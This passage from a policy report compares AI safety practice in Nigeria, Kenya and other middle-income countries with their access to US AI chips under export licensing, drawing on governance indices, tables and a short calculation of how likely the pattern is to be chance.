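The Nigerian government and Awarri have also set their own terms. In the N-ATLaS licence, they ban unlawful surveillance, disinformation and military use, and tell users to report accuracy, bias and limitations openly. Projects with more than 1,000 active users need a separate commercial licence, which the government could use to require a safety test in each language before a large launch. Nigeria would control this form of conditional access, although a company could avoid the test by fine-tuning Llama itself. TechCabal reports that the first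 release was meant for developers rather than the general public, so there is still time to add such a test before many people use the model.

Whitehead (2026) reports in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* that Nigeria, Kenya, Benin, Namibia and Togo are working with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, to extend Nigeria's approach to other African languages. If they do so without adding safety tests, they will spread the gap in safety testing to those languages too.

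### How Kenya joined the testing network

In September 2024, the US Commerce and State Departments announced the first members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, the only middle-income country. Within four months, the Commerce Department had invited Kenya to help test AI models and had published a rule that would have capped chip exports to Kenya. The rule did not require Kenya to do any testing.

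Kenya did not have an AI safety institute when it joined the network. The reasons for the invitation are not well documented, but diplomacy probably helped. President William Ruto had made a state visit to Washington that May, and Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

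Thigo is the most visible representative of Kenya's work on AI safety, but as a special envoy he is a diplomat, not the head of a laboratory. It is unclear which Kenyan agency employs the people who do the testing, or whether they have a permanent budget. Kenya's clearest contribution is its part in the joint exercise that found uneven safeguards in Kiswahili.

Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is now working on a declaration about AI safety with countries including Britain and Australia, and is particularly concerned about children. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September Kenya agreed on a cooperation framework with the company, days after Anthropic had named the country in a threat report. Anthropic's threat reports could help Kenyan officials learn about misuse, but they cover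 only the company's own models and come out when it chooses.

The invitation seems to have done more for safety practice in Kenya than any US access condition has done in either country, though those conditions have done little. Kenya may have received the invitation because its officials were already interested in AI safety, in which case some of this work might have happened anyway.

Nigeria's experience also suggests that researchers can do good work without an invitation. AfriGuard has nearly three times as many prompts per language as the joint exercise, and some of its researchers are at the universities of Lagos and Ilorin and at Bayero University in Kano. Kenya, however, gained a direct link between testing and government. A regulator in Nairobi can ask the other members how they test models, while no official body has to act on the Nigerian researchers' results.

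### Safety practice in both countries in late 2026

The table uses the same standard as those for Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.

| Part of safety practice | Nigeria | Kenya | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on developers and deployers | Partly: data protection law applies, but the digital economy bill is apparently not yet law | Partly: data protection law applies, and an AI policy is in preparation | THISDAY; Kimaiyo, in *Kenya moves towards AI policy* |
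| A public body able to test models | Not at all: no sign of one that tests for safety | Partly: it has taken part in joint tests, but has no clear permanent body | Vij and colleagues |
| Safeguards on models in use | Partly: they depend on the supplier, and N-ATLaS has no published refusal tests | Partly: they depend on the supplier, with uneven results in Kiswahili | Awarri Technologies; Vij and colleagues |
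| Incident reporting | Partly: for breaches of personal data | Partly: for breaches of personal data | National data protection laws |
| Security of chips and model weights | Partly: US checks on Chinese data-centre customers apply | Partly: the same US checks apply | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The security scores have the weakest support, because they depend on the new US rule and little is publicly known about how data centres in Lagos or Nairobi protect their chips. The safeguards scores are as uncertain as those for the other three countries. Kenya's lead in testing depends on a few joint exercises, and its testing score would fall to "not at all" if that work relied on temporary staff whom the government has not kept.

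## Comparing safety practice across countries with different chip access

Middle-income countries with easier access to American AI chips don't clearly have more or less safety practice than the rest. In a sample of twelve, the only two with a general AI law in force have needed US chip licences since late 2023, while the only two with even a partial public testing body need no licence. Both patterns could easily be chance. The countries also differ in so many other ways that even a much clearer pattern would be weak evidence about cause.

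### Twelve countries in three groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into groups for US export controls. Since late 2023, exporting advanced chips to a country in its national security, missile technology or arms embargo columns (D:1, D:4 and D:5) has required a licence, with some exceptions, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The nuclear column and the chemical and biological column do not trigger the requirement.

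Vietnam and Kazakhstan are in Country Group D:1, and Egypt and Jordan are in D:4. Egypt, Jordan and Kazakhstan were already in these groups in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2021 list, more than a year before the first AI chip controls. These countries therefore need licences because of older worries about missiles and military technology, not because of their AI policy.

The second group is the four middle-income countries named in November 2026. Countries in the third group need no national licence. Mexico and South Africa also belong in the third group, but apparently neither has a general AI law, so adding them would not change the comparison much.

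In the table, a binding AI law is a general law in force that puts duties on companies developing or using AI. Strategies, bills, data protection laws and rules about a single use of AI do not count. The last column shows membership of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of testing bodies that Kenya joined.

| Country | Chip licence needed | Binding general AI law | Public testing body | Network member |
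|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Since late 2023 | Yes: passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | No sign of one | No |
| Kazakhstan | Since late 2023 | Yes: signed November 2025, in force January 2026 | No sign of one | No |
| Egypt | Since late 2023 | Apparently not | No sign of one | No |
| Jordan | Since late 2023 | Apparently not | No sign of one | No |
| Brazil | Since November 2026 | No: the Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Planned | No |
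| Indonesia | Since November 2026 | No: regulation drafted by July 2026, apparently unsigned | No sign of one | No |
| Malaysia | Since November 2026 | No: bill due in early 2027 | Planned | No |
| Thailand | Since November 2026 | Apparently not | No sign of one | No |
| India | No | Apparently not, but rules on labelling AI-generated content since February 2026 | Partly: institute announced January 2025 | No |
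| Kenya | No | Apparently not | Partly: joint tests published January 2026 | Yes: November 2024 |
| Nigeria | No | Apparently not: bill in third reading in July 2026 | No sign of one | No |
| Philippines | No | Apparently not | No sign of one | No |

A "yes" in the table can overstate what a law does. Vietnam's law requires reports of serious incidents and checks on high-risk systems before use, which are two of the five parts of safety practice. But systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. For example, a Hanoi hospital that installed a diagnostic system in 2025 can run it without the new checks until September 2027.

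A count of AI policy frameworks in Southeast Asia would greatly overstate how many safety duties regulators can enforce today. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* groups Vietnam and Malaysia as countries that have established domestic policy frameworks, although Malaysia does not yet have an AI law. The Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026), a chart of rules in six countries, includes drafts that are not in force among its 2026 entries.

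### How easily the pattern could be chance

Suppose two AI laws fell at random on these twelve countries. Wherever the first one landed, three of the remaining eleven countries would be in the same group, so the chance of both landing in one group is:

3 ÷ 11 ≈ 27%

The same calculation applies to the two partial testing bodies in the third group. Chance alone would produce the pattern more than a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence.

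The result also depends on which countries are in the table. If the first group includes only Vietnam and Egypt, one of the two has an AI law. If Kyrgyzstan replaces Jordan, and Kyrgyzstan's 2025 Digital Code, which has a chapter on AI, counts as an AI law, then three of the four countries have one. Kyrgyzstan is also in Group D, so there is no strong reason to prefer one version of the table.

Politics is a plausible explanation for the early laws. Vietnam is a one-party state and Kazakhstan's president dominates its parliament, so a bill the government wants can pass within months. Brazil's bill has spent two years in the lower house. Egypt also has a powerful president but apparently no AI law, so this explanation is also incomplete.

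### A licence requirement is a poor measure of access

The groups show which countries need permission, not which have chips. In April 2024, the Vietnamese technology company FPT and Nvidia announced a $200 million AI data centre, and Indosat and Nvidia announced a plan for the same sum in Indonesia. Of the two countries, only Vietnam needed licences at the time.

Kazakhstan announced an agreement for up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips in November 2025, the same month its president signed the country's AI law. The timing is weak evidence that safety duties follow chip deals, as expected under conditional access, because the bill had already been in parliament for months and there is no sign that the United States asked for it. Kenya and Nigeria need no licence but have very few AI chips.

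Better measures of chip access would be the number of chips delivered to each country, the share of licence applications refused and the average wait for a licence. A country whose buyers get every licence within two weeks has easier access in practice than one where nobody can borrow the money to buy chips.

The licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand is also too recent to have affected anything recorded in their rows. Only the first group has needed licences long enough for an effect to show. The AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models do not help distinguish the groups, because both treated all twelve countries alike.

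### Why the network column is nearly empty

Kenya is the only one of the twelve countries that belongs to the testing network. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) listed the same ten members after a 2026 meeting in Seoul as it names in its account of the network's founding in November 2024. Because the network has admitted no one in about two years, membership is weak evidence of which countries do safety work. India, for example, announced a safety institute in January 2025 and is still not a member.

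Among richer countries, network membership does go with chip access. Besides the United States and the EU, the network has eight members, six of which were in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. The other two are Kenya and Singapore. The most likely reason for the overlap is that the US government drew up both lists and put its allies on them. Buyers in Singapore have since come to need chip licences, even though the country led the network's multilingual tests, so doing the testing evidently did not protect it.

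Invitations to the network might depend less on the United States in future. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025. If Malaysia's planned institute opens, the network's decision on whether to admit it will be a better test of the link between membership and chip access than anything in the table.

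### What the country indices score

Most published indices measure something other than safety practice, so comparing their scores with the US lists can't replace the table, even though the indices cover many more countries.

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to comparing safety practice across countries. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, describes how it built the 2026 edition. It hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on laws and policies, whether anyone implements them, civil society work, and enabling conditions. The topics include trust and safety, but also labour, inclusion, the environment and the use of AI in public services. The average country score is about 35 out of 100.

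Non-binding documents count, and in the Global South they make up 78 percent of the cases that the researchers found. In Africa only 21 percent of 170 cases are legally enforceable:

170 × 21% ≈ 36

That is fewer than one enforceable case for each of the 39 African countries in the index.

Nigeria ranked 38th on the index with a score of 45.93, the best result in Africa. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* attributes this recognition to work on AI literacy and children's rights. Both are worthwhile, but neither involves testing whether a model refuses harmful requests in Hausa. Singapore, which has a safety institute and a leading role in joint tests, scored slightly lower at 45.21, and Kenya scored 39.53. Using the index to rank testing capacity would put all three countries in the wrong position.

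The index also stops in September 2025, so it omits the AI laws of Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Kyrgyzstan adopted its Digital Code before that date and came second in Asia.

The Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, asks how well governments can bring AI into public services. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators, and BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) gives these ranks among 195 countries:

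- Thailand: 32nd
- Malaysia: 37th
- Indonesia: 42nd
- Philippines: 49th
- Vietnam: 57th

Vietnam ranks last of the five on the index, although it is the only one with a general AI law in force. The three countries that the United States named in November 2026 rank highest, but AI infrastructure is one of the index's six main parts. More data centres raise a country's score, so a correlation between the index and chip access would be partly circular.

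Thailand does well on the readiness index, but it cannot have scored more than 43.58 on the responsible AI index, because China placed fifth in Asia with that score. The same is true of Malaysia and Indonesia, and all three scored below Nigeria. Brazil scored 63.3, ten points more than the United States, although it had not passed its main AI bill.

Comparing editions of the same index can also mislead. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 31st in AI responsibility index* reports that the country scored 35.46 in the first Global Index on Responsible AI in 2024. Two years later, that score would have been about average.

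A country's ranking also depends on who makes the index. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes an AI governance index, released at a conference in China, that ranks the United States first and China second worldwide. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, both countries score lower than Brazil, Chile and Colombia. The makers of the indexes may all be sincere, but they have different ideas of good governance.

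### A list of state-backed AI projects

The *Sovereign AI Index*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in April 2026, catalogues projects without scoring countries. Under its methodology, a project must have real government support, a stated national interest and a substantial investment in computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data, minimums low enough to include poorer countries.

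The CNAS index is a reasonable measure of how much governments want their own AI, but it does not measure safety practice. CNAS deliberately excludes laws and governance frameworks that come without technology spending, so Vietnam's AI law would not qualify for an entry. A supercomputer would qualify even if it came with no safety testing.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries as of August 2026. India had the most, with 11, and Egypt and the Philippines had just joined the list. Projects are therefore starting both in countries that face a licence requirement and in countries that don't. American suppliers remain hard to avoid, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds Nvidia chips in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

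Chinese companies' models or technical help appear in projects in six countries. Egypt, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates needed chip licences before 2025, while Singapore, Thailand and Uganda did not. Three out of six looks high, since only a minority of countries needed licences, but it is hard to see why a licence requirement would cause displacement towards Chinese models. A government can fine-tune a small Chinese model on a handful of chips, but it can do the same with an American one just as easily. Quality in Arabic or Kazakh, price and diplomatic ties with China are all plausible reasons for choosing the Chinese one.

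The list includes 51 new projects from the second half of 2025 and 41 from the first half of 2026. A jump in the second half of 2026 would fit the prediction that the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models makes governments hedge, although many of those projects would have been in planning for a year or more.

### What people in these countries say

Researchers could ask officials and developers whether access rules changed their decisions. The answers would be more direct evidence than any ranking.

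A 30-country survey reported in CRN Asia's *Asia loves AI* asked whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Indonesia 76 percent did, as did 73 percent in Malaysia and 70 percent in Thailand, compared with 54 percent on average and 31 percent in the United States. This trust may make it easier for Southeast Asian governments to pass AI rules. But the question was not about chips or export controls, and the public would not know much about a data centre's licence problems.

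Complaints about computing power are easy to misread. Jonathan Shock, interim head of the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, says in a statement quoted by CNAS that African researchers "have been held back by a lack of access to the computing power" AI needs. South Africa needs no US chip licence. The remedy there is a grant of about $4.2 million, backed by British and Canadian public money, which would buy at most 168 H100s at $25,000 each. If a survey asked only whether researchers lacked chips, those in Cape Town and Hanoi would both say yes, but for different reasons.

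Lawfare (2026) lists reducing dependence on a single provider as one of six motives for sovereign AI programmes. This is an analyst's interpretation of government projects, and the reasons officials give foreign audiences may differ from the reasons the projects were funded. Indonesia's call for workload checks after the November rule is closer to direct evidence.

The public comments on the November rule should contain more evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security is collecting them under the number BIS-2026-0628, and companies that submit confidential information must also file a public version. Most commenters will probably be companies that the rule costs money, so their general claims that it harms AI in Brazil or Thailand should carry little weight. A comment would be more useful if it described a particular decision, such as a university hosting a different model because its chips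 did not arrive, or a testing body having to postpone its work.

A survey would need neutral wording for the same reason. "Do US export controls hold back AI safety in your country?" invites agreement. A better version asks which model an organisation planned to use a year ago, which one it uses now, and why it changed, without mentioning export controls. The sample would also have to be large. With 200 organisations in Thailand and 200 in the Philippines, and answers that split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the countries is about 10 percentage points, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

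### Bills that were already on the way

The listing followed data-centre growth and fears about Chinese customers. Both tend to come with a large AI industry, which also gives governments more reason to regulate. The four countries named in November might therefore pass AI laws sooner than Kenya or the Philippines even if the chip rule had no effect on them.

The licence requirement's effect on AI laws could be misread in 2027. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are all preparing AI rules, and the OECD describes Thailand as in advanced discussions. If all four finish, the group will go from no AI laws to four within about a year of being listed. Some observers will surely credit the licence requirement for this, and others will blame it if the bills fail.

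The drafts are better evidence of whether the US chip rule influenced these governments. All four had begun drafting before the US announced the rule, so if duties to identify data-centre customers or report large training runs appear only in texts written after the announcement, that would suggest the rule had some influence.
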